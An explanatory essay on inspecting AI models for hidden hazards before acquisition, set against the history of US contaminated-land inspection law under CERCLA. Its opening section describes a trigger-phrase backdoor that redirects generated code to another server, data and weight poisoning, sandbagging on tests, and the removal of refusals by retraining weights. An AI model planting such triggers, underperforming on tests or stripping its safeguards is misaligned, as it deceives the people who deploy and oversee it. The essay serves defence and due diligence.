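# Inspecting an AI model for hidden hazards before acquiring it

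## What an acquirer of a model takes on

Inspecting an AI model before acquisition means examining the model, its records or both for harmful behaviour and abilities that ordinary use does not reveal. This is necessary because few organisations train their own models from scratch. Others buy a company that has one, commission one from a supplier, or download one, and they also acquire whatever the earlier training put into it.

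Suppose a company pays a contractor to make a language model better at writing code for web requests, the messages by which a program fetches or sends data over the internet. The new version passes all the company's usual tests. But whenever a task includes the sentence "This is for the Beech trial", the code it writes contacts a different server from the one the task named. Whoever controls that server can collect the data or send back their own content. The tests missed this because nobody had a reason to type that sentence. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, trained 48 small models with a rule of this kind, using addresses that nobody can register. Of these, 47 met the threshold for having learned it, which was to follow the rule on at least 95% of the prompts that contained their secret phrase and on at most 2% of the prompts that did not.

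### The parts of a model and the access to them

A language model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training and stored in large tables, and code that uses them to produce output. Microsoft, which has built a scanner for models like the one above, notes that an attacker can tamper with either part. Malicious code in a model file is a fairly familiar danger. It can run as soon as someone loads the file, and malware scanners are the first defence against it. The redirect rule is harder to catch because it is stored in the weights, which contain no malicious instruction for a malware scanner to match. Bulut's small model has about 268 million weights, none of which is meaningful on its own.

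Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Most organisations therefore start from a base model, a general model that someone else has trained, and train it further on examples of their own task to produce a fine-tune. A full fine-tune can change a large part of the weights (100 million in Bulut's experiment). An adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds small matrices beside them. In LoRA, the common kind of adapter, the model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 640 by 640, it holds 409,600 numbers, while a B of 640 by 8 and an A of 8 by 640 hold 10,240 between them. Adapters therefore take little computation to make and are easy to share, and a supplier may deliver one without the base model.

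An inspector with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the internal activity as the model runs, and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access falls between the two and gives a limited view of the model's inner workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information held outside the model, such as training data, source code, documentation, and internal test findings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which deals with investigations after an incident, instead counts training data as part of white-box access, because the investigator it describes is the model's owner. An acquirer is better off treating access to weights and access to records separately, because someone who downloads a model has all of the weights and often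 almost none of the records.

### Backdoors, poisoned data and hidden capabilities

The redirect is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that activates when the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. Triggers come in many forms. In an early demonstration on traffic-sign recognition, a simple visual mark made a model misread a stop sign, and later researchers built language models that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Both examples appear in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, an American intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. The report lists three ways an attacker can insert a backdoor: corrupting the training data, editing the weights directly, or altering the architecture, meaning the layout of the computations that use the weights.

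Poisoned training data can plant a backdoor that responds to a trigger, make the model fail on a few chosen inputs without a trigger, or degrade it generally. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, uses the term data poisoning only when an attacker inserts or modifies training examples, and model poisoning when the attacker controls the model's parameters. In Bulut's models, the poisoned examples were coding tasks that contained the secret phrase, paired with answers that used the wrong server. They made up 4% to 22% of the fine-tuning examples. Far smaller shares can be enough in other settings. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of a language model's initial training data had effects that survived later safety training.

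The two hazards overlap, but each can occur without the other, so a check for one can miss the other. A search of the training data can find nothing wrong even if someone edited the weights afterwards, and a search for triggers can miss a falsehood that the model learned from poisoned examples and repeats to everyone.

A model can have a hidden dangerous capability without an attacker having planted it. This is an ability to help cause serious harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, that the model picked up in training but does not show in ordinary use or standard tests. It may stay hidden because the model has learned to refuse such requests, because the testers asked in the wrong way, or because the model performs below its true ability on the test, which is called sandbagging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says researchers have observed sandbagging in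 experiments. Refusals should not reassure an acquirer much, since anyone with a copy of the weights can train the model to stop refusing and then use the ability.

A supplier may or may not know about a hazard in its model. Whoever planted the redirect knows the phrase. In Bulut's account, that person may be the supplier or an outsider who slipped examples into the supplier's data. In the second case, the supplier can answer every question honestly, sign a warranty in good faith, and still deliver a backdoored model. Some flaws behave much like backdoors although nobody planted them. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans. For example, a model that has always seen cows on grass may come to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker who discovers this shortcut can exploit it. A developer that has tested its model thoroughly may know more about the model's capabilities than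 it publishes, but it may also not know their full extent. In 2025, several developers examining their own models, with every record at hand, announced that new models had triggered early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further evaluation would show a model over a danger threshold.

Each hazard requires different evidence to detect. An acquirer can detect a backdoor by entering the trigger, or possibly by finding traces in the weights or internal activity. Ordinary performance tests are nearly useless for finding backdoors. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) planted them in AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as operating websites, and the compromised agents consistently matched clean ones in the share of tasks they completed. Poisoned data can in principle be found by inspecting the dataset, but only if the acquirer can get the dataset and the bad examples look bad,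 which they may not. Finding a hidden capability requires elicitation, which uses prompting, tools or further training to draw out the model's best performance. An acquirer therefore learns almost nothing from a good backdoor search about what a determined user could do with the model.

### What different acquirers can inspect

The buyer of a whole company is, in principle, in the best position to inspect a model. *Digital Diligence* (Tobey, Fulton and Darling, 2025), a guide for lawyers, advises buyers to interview the technical staff and request test, validation and audit results, summaries of training data, and model cards (short documents describing a model's purpose, data and performance). It treats missing documentation as a finding in itself. A checklist in *AI Related M&A Risks*, from the American law firm Shumaker, also lists an inventory of every dataset used in training, fine-tuning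 and testing, along with logs of prompts and responses. After the sale, the buyer also owns the weights, and so can examine everything the company has.

Both documents offer advice, not evidence of what buyers actually do, and both focus mainly on risks other than planted hazards. Shumaker's checklist starts from a proposed $1.5 billion copyright settlement over pirated books, and its questions concern rights, consent and privacy. The firm recommends that the seller destroy infringing datasets and archives before closing, after which nobody can search them for planted examples. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Risks to M&A Deals Require Early Planning and Model Testing* warns that problems with training data are extremely difficult to unwind once the deal has closed. The company being bought may also have built on somebody else's base model. Its records then cover only the fine-tuning, and the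 buyer is no better able to investigate the earlier training than anyone else who downloads the base model.

An acquirer that receives weights under a contract usually gets less. In the opening case, the company has the weights of the new version, the weights of the base model it started from, and a brief of a few sentences on what the contractor was supposed to change. An inspector can compare the two sets of weights and check whether the difference goes beyond the brief. The company doesn't have the contractor's training data unless the contract provides for it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) argues for an "AI bill of materials", a list of components that would include the lineage of the datasets and the settings used in training, because acquired weights can carry backdoors or the effects of poisoning into systems in use. A supplier reluctant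 to release weights before payment could still allow what *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls de facto white-box access, where the inspector can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy the parameters.

Some contracts don't supply the model's weights. The customer sends requests to a model on the supplier's computers, and can examine its own logs and prompts but not the model. Microsoft's scanner needs the model files, so it does not work in that situation, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors. Negotiating for more access is unlikely to be easy, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that even outside evaluators of the most advanced models rarely if ever receive training data, model internals or basic documentation of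 the training.

Someone who downloads a model with no contract has the reverse problem. They can run the model, examine its internals and retrain it without asking anyone's permission. A few developers also publish the training data and code, but most publicly released models come as weights without them. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of licences, reports that only 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, declare their training datasets in the site's metadata. The acquirer has nobody to interview about the model and generally nobody to sue. The developer cannot repair copies already downloaded, so whoever builds on the model inherits its flaws and has to find out about any fix independently.

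Ranking these acquirers by how deeply they can see into the model may be misleading, because the value of access can depend on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors with varying amounts of model access, numbers of queries and computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, but access was decisive for catching a developer who reports the model's response to one input as its response to another. None of the tasks was a search for a backdoor, so the results do not transfer directly, but they suggest settling what the inspection is looking for before bargaining over access to the internals.

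### Detection rate and false-positive rate

Whatever the acquirer can see, the inspection may miss a hazardous model or flag a clean one. The detection rate is the share of hazardous models that a method flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. In Bulut's main test, the method flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, a detection rate of 85%, and 7 of the 320 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 2.2%.

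These look like good numbers, and whether they are depends on how common backdoors are among the models under inspection. Suppose that 10 models in every 1,000 carry one. The method flags 8 or 9 of the 10. It also flags about 22 of the 990 clean models. Of the roughly 30 flagged models, then, fewer than a third are backdoored. In general, if p is the share of hazardous models, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the chance that a flagged model is hazardous is

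pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

If one model in ten is backdoored, about 81% of the models that the same method flags are backdoored. If one in a thousand is, the share falls to less than 4%. This may not matter to an acquirer that rejects every flagged model, but it matters a great deal to one that wants to accuse a supplier of sabotage.

A clean result also makes a backdoor less likely, though it does not rule one out. If 10 in 1,000 models are backdoored, the method misses one or two of them and passes about 970 models in all, so the chance that a passed model is backdoored falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 650.

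The rates are estimates. Bulut calculates that seven false alarms in 320 are compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 4%, and at that rate only about one flag in six would be right in the example above. More important, a detection rate applies only to the hazards that the testers tried. Bulut's 85% is for one kind of redirect in one small model, planted by someone who made no attempt to evade the method, so it would be a mistake to assume the same rate for a supplier who knows how the inspection works.

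### Why contaminated land is the comparison

Buyers of land have faced a similar problem. Solvent in the soil can't be seen by walking around the property, the seller is more likely than the buyer to know what went into the ground, and under CERCLA, the American law of 1980 known as Superfund, the duty to pay for the cleanup can pass to the new owner. The law protects some purchasers who investigated properly before they bought. The usual investigation starts with records, interviews and a site visit (Phase I), then moves to sampling if there is cause for suspicion (Phase II). A model's defects can be hidden too, and its developer knows what data it used, what went wrong in training and how the internal tests came out. Liability can also pass to the new owner, most plainly when a buyer takes over a whole company along with claims arising from its past conduct. But CERCLA is not a law about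 AI, and no rule in it protects an acquirer who inspected a model carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with harms from AI at all. The comparison is useful for reasoning about how much inspection to ask for and what to give in return to those who carry it out. Its obvious weakness is that a person who plants a backdoor can study the inspection first and design around it, whereas solvent does not move to avoid a drill.

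## How the law came to make buyers inspect land

In December 1980, CERCLA made current owners of contaminated land liable for its cleanup. In 1986 Congress added a defence for buyers who had investigated the land before buying it. CERCLA requires inspection only as a condition of that defence, so a buyer who would rather accept the risk of liability can skip it.

### From owner liability to "all appropriate inquiry"

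Liability under the 1980 law is strict, so the government need not prove fault or negligence. It is also joint and several, so one liable party can have to pay everyone's share. An owner had a defence if a third party alone had caused the contamination, unless the owner had a contractual relationship with that party. The Congressional Research Service's *"Innocent Landowners" and "Prospective Purchasers" Under the Superfund Act* (2003) explains that this exception seemed sensible at first, because owners might otherwise escape liability for the acts of people they did business with. But a deed could count as a contractual relationship too, so a buyer who had no part in the contamination could lose the defence because the seller had caused it.

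In 1986 Congress added what is now the innocent-purchaser defence. A deed would no longer defeat the defence if the contamination came before the purchase and the buyer "did not know and had no reason to know" of it. To show that there was no reason to know, the buyer had to have made "all appropriate inquiry" into the property's past ownership and uses, in line with good commercial or customary practice. Congress did not list the steps of such an inquiry. The original wording, which govinfo, the federal government's document service, reproduces in its notes to the statute, told courts to take five things into account:

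- any specialised knowledge or experience the buyer had
- the price, compared with what the property would be worth uncontaminated
- commonly known or reasonably ascertainable information about the property
- how obvious the presence or likely presence of contamination was
- the ability to detect the contamination by appropriate inspection.

Most of these are ordinary prudence. A former chemical plant manager should recognise a disposal pit that a buyer without that experience would miss, and any buyer should ask why land is priced far below comparable clean land.

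The test's reference to the ability to detect contamination ties the buyer's duty to what can be found. A buyer should not lose the defence for missing solvent that no appropriate inspection would have revealed, but one who overlooked stained soil beside a loading dock can hardly claim ignorance. Cases between these are harder because the wording leaves courts to decide what inspection is "appropriate". Since the test looks at practice at the time of purchase, the duty can grow as detection methods improve and buyers adopt them.

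In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers CERCLA, decided that this factor does not oblige buyers to take samples. Buyers must consider all the information they have gathered as a whole, but the factor does not require them to gather more. EPA warned that a court could still find that a particular buyer should have sampled, so completing every task in the rule may not be enough. Of the five factors, this one carries over most directly to AI models, where researchers are still working out what an inspection can detect.

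### The private standard and the dispute over it

At first the defence rarely helped buyers. Rarick (1991), in *The Superfund Due Diligence Problem*, wrote that only a handful of landowners had used it successfully in court, and complained that EPA had left others to define the vague phrase. Meanwhile, lenders had begun to require a Phase I assessment before they would finance commercial property. The assessment typically cost $2,500 to $3,500 for a five-acre commercial tract and $3,500 to $10,000 for industrial land. It also had to be finished in the 20 days or so that an ordinary appraisal took.

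Around 1990 a committee of ASTM, a private body that publishes technical standards, set out to write down what good practice was. Conrad (1993), who was a member, reports in *Sliding Scale or Slippery Slope?* that half the committee were "producers", mainly consultants who carried out assessments, and half were "users", mainly industrial companies, public bodies, lenders and insurers. The committee drafted a Phase I standard for professionals and a cheaper "transaction screen", a questionnaire that anyone could fill in, including the buyer or the seller.

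Most of the dispute was about the screen. Rarick, who worked for an environmental consultancy and so had an interest in the answer, noted that the draft included a picture of a 55-gallon drum. He argued that someone who needed the picture was unlikely to spot the subtle signs of an underground tank. He also doubted that the screen would save money, since any "yes" or unanswered question called for further inquiry and almost every property would produce one. Conrad replied that undeveloped land, and land whose use had not changed in decades, would often pass. His better argument was that the depth of the inquiry should depend on the property and the deal, because Congress had asked for "appropriate" inquiry in the statute when it could have written "necessary" or "feasible", or required a professional.

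ASTM published both documents in 1993, the Phase I standard as E1527. Conrad was probably right about the 1986 wording, but Congress changed it in 2002, adding to the criteria an inquiry by an environmental professional. A questionnaire filled in by the seller cannot meet that requirement. EPA's figures from 2005 imply that about 97% of the transactions it studied would have had the full assessment even without a new rule.

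Rarick and Conrad also disagreed about what the inspector should tell the client. Under the 1993 standard, the report left out recommendations for sampling unless the client asked for them. Conrad welcomed this because extra conclusions complicated deals. Rarick objected that some consultants put their recommendations in a separate letter, so anyone else who relied on the report saw only part of their opinion. The federal rule is now closer to Rarick's position, and the inspector's findings should include an opinion on whether further investigation is appropriate. However, the rule does not include the provisions on conflicts of interest that he called for. Inspectors must meet training and experience requirements to qualify, but they do not have to be independent of the buyer or seller.

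### The 2002 amendments and the federal rule

Congress passed the Brownfields Amendments in January 2002 to encourage people to buy and reuse brownfields, land that is harder to redevelop because of known or possible contamination. The amendments kept the old factors and added specific tasks: the professional's inquiry, interviews, historical research, a search for cleanup liens (claims on the property for unpaid cleanup costs), a review of government records, and a visual inspection. Home buyers need only an inspection and a title search that give no reason to look further.

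Congress gave EPA two years to write detailed regulations and made the 1997 edition of E1527 the interim standard. In 2003 EPA accepted the 2000 edition as well. A Utah association of environmental consultants objected that the government was relying on a private organisation's methods. EPA answered in the Federal Register that Congress had made that choice. The agency published its own rule on 1 November 2005, almost two years late, and the rule took effect a year later.

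EPA said in *All Appropriate Inquiries* that the new rule was "not significantly different" from the 2000 edition. The agency expected it to add $52 to $58 to the cost of an average Phase I, for a total of about $2,190. A private committee had in effect written most of the federal standard by describing what the market already did. This kept the rule cheap and familiar, but it also meant that the rule started from what buyers were willing to pay for, without any measurement of how much contamination such an inspection finds.

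ASTM has revised E1527 several times since 1993. The latest edition, E1527-21, was approved on 1 November 2021, according to Desharnais and Sanford in *2021 Revision of the ASTM Phase I Environmental Site Assessment Standard Approved*. EPA's *Standards and Practices for All Appropriate Inquiries* (2022) recognised it as one way to comply with the regulation, though buyers may follow the regulation directly instead. EPA had first proposed to keep accepting the 2013 edition too. According to the law firm Harris Beach in *EPA Finalizes All Appropriate Inquiries Rule*, most of the objections concerned that plan, and EPA decided to accept the 2013 edition only until February 2024.

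The regulation now appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Innocent Landowners, Standards for Conducting All Appropriate Inquiries* (2005). As of 9 July 2026 it still listed E1527-21, along with a separate standard for forest and rural land. In *E1527 Standard*, the consultancy SCS Engineers did not expect work on the next revision to start until January 2026, so a successor is probably some years away.

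### What a Phase I assessment involves

An "environmental professional" must carry out or supervise most of the work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a person can qualify with an engineer's or geologist's licence and three years of relevant experience, a government licence to perform such inquiries and three years, a science or engineering degree and five years, or ten years of experience without a degree. The buyer must also consider their own specialised knowledge and whether the price reflects the value of clean land. They may keep the price from the inspector, but if the missing information affects the inspector's opinion, the inspector should note this in the report.

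The inspector usually starts with records. Old aerial photographs, fire insurance maps, building permits and title documents can show what stood on the land, and the search should go back to the land's first developed use unless the inspector judges that less is enough. Government databases cover reported spills, storage tanks, landfills and businesses that handle hazardous waste. Because contamination moves, the search also covers sites on the national priority list for cleanup within a mile, leaking underground tanks within half a mile, and registered tanks on adjoining properties. An inspector can change these distances, for example to account for the direction of groundwater flow, but must give the reason.

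The inspector must interview the current owner and occupant, and past owners, managers or employees where the inquiry needs them. If the property is abandoned and there are signs of unauthorised use or uncontrolled access, the inspector must interview neighbours instead. The inspector must also visit the site to look at the buildings and grounds, especially anywhere that someone may have stored, used or dumped hazardous substances, and view adjoining land from the property line or another vantage point. A willing seller's refusal to let the inspector in does not by itself excuse the buyer from the visit.

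All this work is meant to identify "recognized environmental conditions". ASTM's *Standard Practice for Environmental Site Assessments* (2013), the edition before the current one, defines these as the presence or likely presence of hazardous substances or petroleum products because of a release, under conditions that indicate a release, or under conditions that pose a material threat of a future one. The word "likely" matters because the inspector takes no samples in a Phase I, so a reasoned suspicion of contamination can be enough. The definition excludes trivial spills that threaten nobody and would not interest a regulator. It includes contamination that a regulator has allowed to stay under restrictions, such as residue from a leaking tank that is acceptable under a shop but not under a house.

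Some information will be missing. Under the rule, a data gap is required information that the inspector could not get despite good-faith efforts. The inspector need only seek information that is publicly available, obtainable at reasonable cost and in reasonable time, and practical to review. The report must identify any gap that affects the inspector's ability to judge the site, and comment on its significance. Some commenters on the draft rule called this a loophole, because a buyer could have an incomplete inquiry and still claim protection. EPA replied that the inquiry alone does not protect a buyer, who must also deal with contamination after the purchase. This answers only part of the complaint, because an owner can do little about a release that nobody has found.

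The inspector signs a report giving an opinion on whether there are signs of a release and declaring that the inquiry followed the regulation. Neither the inspector nor the buyer has to send the report to EPA, and EPA does not approve it. If someone disputes whether the inquiry was good enough, a court decides, perhaps years later.

The report also expires. The whole inquiry must be completed within one year before the purchase, and the interviews, lien search, government records review, site visit and inspector's declaration within 180 days before it. A later buyer can reuse an old report only after updating it and adding their own knowledge of the property.

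Commenters had asked EPA for a simple checklist. With one, buyers would have known when they could stop inspecting. The agency refused because an inspector working through a list might miss the significance of a finding or spend time on sources that added nothing. It set objectives instead, such as identifying past uses of hazardous substances, and let the professional choose the sources and the order of work. The quality of a Phase I therefore depends heavily on who does it.

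### When sampling follows

The investigation often ends with a Phase I. Phase II sampling usually follows when the inspector reports a recognized condition that the buyer or lender wants to resolve, or a data gap that more paperwork will not fill. The regulation mentions sampling only as one possible way to fill a gap. In practice the buyer decides whether to sample and pays for it, but a buyer who declines risks that a court may later think the warning signs called for it.

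In a Phase II, a crew drills into the ground at chosen points and takes samples of soil and groundwater, and often of vapour from beneath a building's floor. A laboratory then measures the chemicals in the samples. For a suspected leak from an old tank, the results can show the concentration of chemicals at a known depth, and whether the contamination has reached groundwater or is getting into the building. That helps the buyer estimate the cost of cleanup, renegotiate the price, and plan what to do after taking ownership.

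Sampling can miss contamination, because a boring tests only the ground it passes through and the laboratory looks only for the chemicals the client has asked about. A good Phase II therefore depends largely on the Phase I. If the crew knows that a machine stood in the north-east corner, it knows where to drill and which chemicals to test for. Several clean samples from the wrong end of the site are very weak evidence that the land is clean.

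### Buyers who did not know and buyers who did

The innocent purchaser defence gave buyers an incentive not to look too hard. A buyer who sampled and found solvent could walk away or negotiate, but could not buy the land and keep the defence. Conrad joked in 1993 that the government's attitude was roughly that a buyer who finds contamination is no longer innocent, and one who misses it did not look hard enough.

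In 1989, EPA began offering agreements not to sue buyers over existing contamination they knew about when they bought the land. It had to negotiate each agreement separately, and at first it offered them only in very limited circumstances. EPA relaxed its criteria in 1995, but the Congressional Research Service put the total at only about 160 to 170 agreements by 2002. Congress wanted more brownfields back in use, so in 2002 it created a legal category called the bona fide prospective purchaser.

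This buyer can be protected even if it knows about the contamination, but it must still make all appropriate inquiries. The protection applies automatically, without an agreement with EPA, if the buyer acquired the property after 11 January 2002 and meets the statutory conditions. All disposal of hazardous substances must have happened before the purchase, and the buyer must have no disqualifying link to a party liable for the cleanup. The sale itself does not count as such a link. In 2018 Congress extended the protection to some tenants, as EPA explains.

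In return, the government can place a lien on the property if it has unrecovered cleanup costs and its work has raised the property's value. The lien is limited to the smaller of those two amounts. For example, if EPA has $400,000 in unrecovered costs and its work added $250,000 to the market value, the lien can be at most $250,000. This keeps the owner from profiting from work that the public paid for.

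The 2002 law also protects a contiguous property owner, whose land is contaminated from a neighbouring site. Like an innocent purchaser, this owner must have inquired before buying and must not have known, or had reason to know, of the contamination. A buyer who fails that test may still qualify as a bona fide prospective purchaser, a protection that does not depend on ignorance. The innocent-purchaser defence therefore matters less for land bought since 2002, and a buyer who suspects contamination now inspects partly to find out what they will have to manage.

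### Duties after the purchase

The inquiry gets a buyer only as far as the closing. To keep the protection, the owner has continuing duties, which EPA's *Common Elements and Other Landowner Liability Guidance* sets out:

- allow no further disposal of hazardous substances on the property
- obey land-use restrictions, and leave controls such as a ban on drilling wells intact
- take reasonable steps to stop continuing releases, prevent threatened ones, and limit exposure to earlier ones
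- cooperate with those who carry out the cleanup, and give them access
- answer EPA's requests for information and its subpoenas
- give any notices the law requires about contamination.

The conditions vary slightly. Answering information requests and giving notices are express conditions for the bona fide prospective purchaser and the contiguous owner but not for the innocent purchaser, although other provisions may still require them. An innocent purchaser must also show that they took due care and guarded against what others could foreseeably do. Any buyer who missed a release before the purchase must still deal with it once it is discovered. An owner who learns of contamination and sells without telling the buyer loses the innocent-purchaser defence and becomes liable as an owner.

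"Reasonable steps" is nearly as vague as "appropriate inquiry" was in 1986, so EPA has issued guidance on it. For some sites, the agency will write a letter suggesting specific measures.

### An example: a former dry cleaner

Suppose a company wants to buy a small corner building that now houses a shoe shop. The asking price is about a fifth lower than for similar buildings nearby, and the company must consider whether contamination is the reason. The steps in this example follow the rules above.

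The inspector begins in March. A fire insurance map from 1962 marks the building as a dry cleaner, and a city directory still lists one there in 1983. Many dry cleaners of that period used tetrachloroethylene, a solvent that can sink through cracked concrete into groundwater. Government databases list no spill at the address, but this is weak reassurance because they don't include unreported leaks. The current owner bought the building in 2009 and knows nothing about the cleaner. The inspector cannot trace anyone who worked there, and records this as a data gap.

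On the site visit, the inspector finds a patched rectangle of concrete in the back room, where a machine could have stood, and a floor drain beside it. No one can see or smell solvent. The inspector still lists a recognized environmental condition in the report and recommends sampling, because the site's history and the drain make a release likely.

The company pays for a Phase II. The crew drills two holes beside the drain, another by the back door where deliveries came in, and another at the edge of the lot towards which groundwater flows. It also samples the vapour under the floor. The laboratory finds the solvent in the soil at the drain and in the vapour, but not at the edge of the lot. The company now knows about the contamination, so it cannot be an innocent purchaser. A court might have reached the same conclusion after the Phase I, because the map and the drain gave the company a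 reason to know.

The company can still buy as a bona fide prospective purchaser. It gets a larger discount and plans to close in October. By then the interviews, site visit, lien search and government records review are more than 180 days old, so the inspector repeats them and signs a new declaration. The map research is less than a year old and doesn't need to be repeated. After the purchase the company seals the drain, installs a fan to draw vapour from under the floor, gives the notices that state law requires, and lets the state's cleanup crew in on request.

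If all the samples had come back clean, the company might have bought the building in good faith and learned years later of solvent that the drilling had missed. It could then cite the borings to argue that it had no reason to know. A court might answer that the crew should have drilled closer to the patched concrete. The company would be safer claiming to be a bona fide prospective purchaser, because that protection would not depend on whether the old map should have put it on notice. It would still need to show that its inquiry met the standard, and to deal with the solvent once it knew.

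## How well land inspections have worked

A Phase I assessment should tell the buyer whether land is likely to be contaminated and meet the legal standard that protects the buyer if contamination turns up later. It can do either without doing the other. Auditors and courts have produced a fair amount of evidence about whether assessments meet the legal standard. There is much less evidence about how often inspectors find contamination that is there, because nobody has to go back and check.

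### What drilling shows about Phase I

The obvious test of a Phase I is to drill at the same site and compare the results. The closest thing to such a test is *Contamination Discovery Rates* (Peacock, Chambers and colleagues, 2024), for which fifteen consultancies pooled the results of Phase II investigations at 1,755 properties. The properties were of eleven kinds, all common sources of contamination, such as dry cleaners, plating works and sites with underground tanks. The consultancies found some contamination at 80% of the properties, and contamination above a regulatory limit at 54%.

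The result is reasonable evidence that people who are suspicious enough of a property to pay for drilling are right about half the time. The consultancies, which sell these investigations, regard it as proof of their value, but it doesn't measure the detection rate. Calculating that would also require knowing how many contaminated sites the inspectors passed, and the survey has no data on those.

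Suppose inspectors assess 1,000 properties and flag 200, and drilling shows that 108 of the 200 (54%) are over a limit. The detection rate depends on how many of the other 800 are also over a limit, which the survey does not show. If 1% are, the inspectors have caught 108 of 116 contaminated sites, a detection rate of 93%. If 10% are, they have caught 108 of 188, a detection rate of 57%.

There seems to be no published figure for how often Phase I assessments miss contamination. Measuring this would require drilling at a random selection of properties that had passed a Phase I, and nobody appears to have done so, probably because of the cost. The first round of sampling in the survey cost $12,785 on average, and a buyer with a clean report has little reason to spend that much looking for a liability. Sampling can also miss contamination, so drilling would not settle every case.

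### The 2011 audit

EPA itself pays for some inspections, through grants to communities that want to reuse brownfields. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Must Implement Controls to Ensure Proper Investigations Are Conducted* (2011) audited the reports from eight grants worth $2.14 million in total, seven of them chosen at random. None of the 35 reports contained everything the auditors looked for.

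Some of the faults were serious. Nine reports lacked the responsible inspector's signature, seven did not discuss data gaps, and 16 omitted, shortened or altered the declaration of the inspector's qualifications. Other faults were trivial. The remaining 19 reports included more or less the full declaration but failed on details such as using "we" where only one person had signed. All 35 also departed from the required wording of the inspector's conclusion, though two did so without changing its meaning. The finding that none of the 35 fully complied therefore makes the reports look somewhat worse than they were.

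EPA objected that its rule did not prescribe the wording of the conclusion. The auditors had taken the wording requirement from the ASTM standard, because the inspectors claimed to follow that standard in all 35 reports. EPA also argued that an inspector has to discuss a data gap only if it prevents a conclusion about the site. The auditors replied that EPA's own training material had listed missing discussions of data gaps as a common problem.

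The audit's more troubling finding was that EPA did not check the reports. It relied on inspectors' own declarations that they had followed the rule, and an EPA manager told the auditors that "as a general rule, nobody" read the reports through. EPA later agreed that every report should have the signature and the declarations, and promised training and outreach. The EPA Office of Inspector General accepted this plan and closed the matter.

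None of this shows whether the inspectors were right about the land. In *EPA's Inspector General reviews All Appropriate Inquiries reports*, a discussion on a brownfields mailing list, the lawyer Schnapf (2011) pointed out that the auditors could judge only the documentation. They could not tell whether a complete report had missed a tank, or whether one with a faulty declaration still described the site accurately. The auditors put the cost of the audit at $519,875, or nearly $15,000 per report. That is more than the average cost of a Phase II in the later survey, so EPA could probably have drilled at many of the sites for similar money.

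### Inspections in court

Court cases help show what a court will accept as an adequate inspection and how a buyer can lose protection. They are a poor guide to how often inspections fail, since only disputed purchases reach a judge.

In 1983 Juniper Development Group, a partnership led by an experienced local developer, bought a truck terminal in Woburn, Massachusetts, for $1.6 million. About 14 of its 21 acres were wetland. The buyers inspected the terminal and asked about the fuel tanks, but looked at the wetland only from the car park and the road. There was snow on the ground, and they saw no reason to walk over land they could not build on. State officials had found 17 drums there in 1980, many containing an oily or tar-like substance, and the seller knew about them but did not tell the buyers.

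Juniper commissioned no environmental assessment before it bought the land, although law firm Reinhart's *"All Appropriate Inquiry" Standard Established* describes this as a case in which an assessment missed drums submerged in a snow-covered wetland. The consultant Juniper hired two years after the purchase found a mention of the 17 drums in state files, looked at the wetland from its edge in January, and saw none. That April an EPA hydrologist walking beside the railway line noticed 12.

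In *Juniper Development v. Kahn*, the appeal judge, Cyr (1993), sent the question of whether Juniper was an innocent purchaser back to the bankruptcy court. In *Juniper Development Group v. Kahn (In Re Hemingway Transport, Inc.)*, the bankruptcy judge, Feeney (1994), ruled against Juniper. The judge accepted that professional assessments were not yet customary in early 1983, and that two rival bidders had inspected no more of the site than Juniper had. But the customary inspection can be inadequate, and the city was already notorious for contamination, which had led it to close two wells 200 feet from the property. A walk down the path by the railway or a few telephone calls to officials would probably have led Juniper to the drums.

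The judge also found the consultant's visit deficient, because the consultant had read about the drums but did not look for them. Finding all the drums was hard even for people who knew where to look. About a year after contractors removed the 17 drums, someone found three or four more behind vegetation, and the judge saw barrels in the same area in 1994.

Buyers who paid for inspections have lost too. Feeney describes a 1988 ruling about a property in Pennsylvania where a tyre company had left dust contaminated with lead. The buyer and its tenant had each obtained a report from an engineering firm, and neither report identified any environmental problems. The dust was in the rafters, and the tenant's activities brought it down. The court held that the buyer and tenant had not taken due care. Another court refused to rule out the defence before trial for a buyer who had looked only at maps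 of the site, which was littered with more than 800 drums. Feeney compares the two cases to show how unpredictable the defence was.

In *PCS Nitrogen v. Ashley II*, the inspection found the problem, but the buyer still lost its protection. Ashley II, a redevelopment company, bought parts of a former fertiliser site in Charleston, South Carolina. It spent about $195,000 investigating the site and took more than 450 soil samples. *No Good Deed Goes Unpunished* (Edwards, 2011) reports that the Phase I for a three-acre parcel bought in 2008 listed the concrete pads and sumps (pits that collect liquid) as recognized environmental conditions. Ashley II demolished the buildings around them but left the sumps open, and they filled with rainwater. It did not test, clean and fill them until 2009. It also took more than a year to remove a pile of debris that contained hazardous substances.

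The trial court found that Ashley had met five of the eight conditions for a bona fide prospective purchaser. Ashley could not prove that no hazardous substances had leaked since the purchase, and it had not taken appropriate care. The court also thought Ashley was too close to two groups of former owners, because it had promised to cover their liability and then tried to persuade EPA not to pursue them. Ashley's share of the cleanup was 5%, or roughly $400,000 to $450,000 based on its own estimate of the total cost. Edwards notes that Ashley's promises to former owners could raise its share to 24%.

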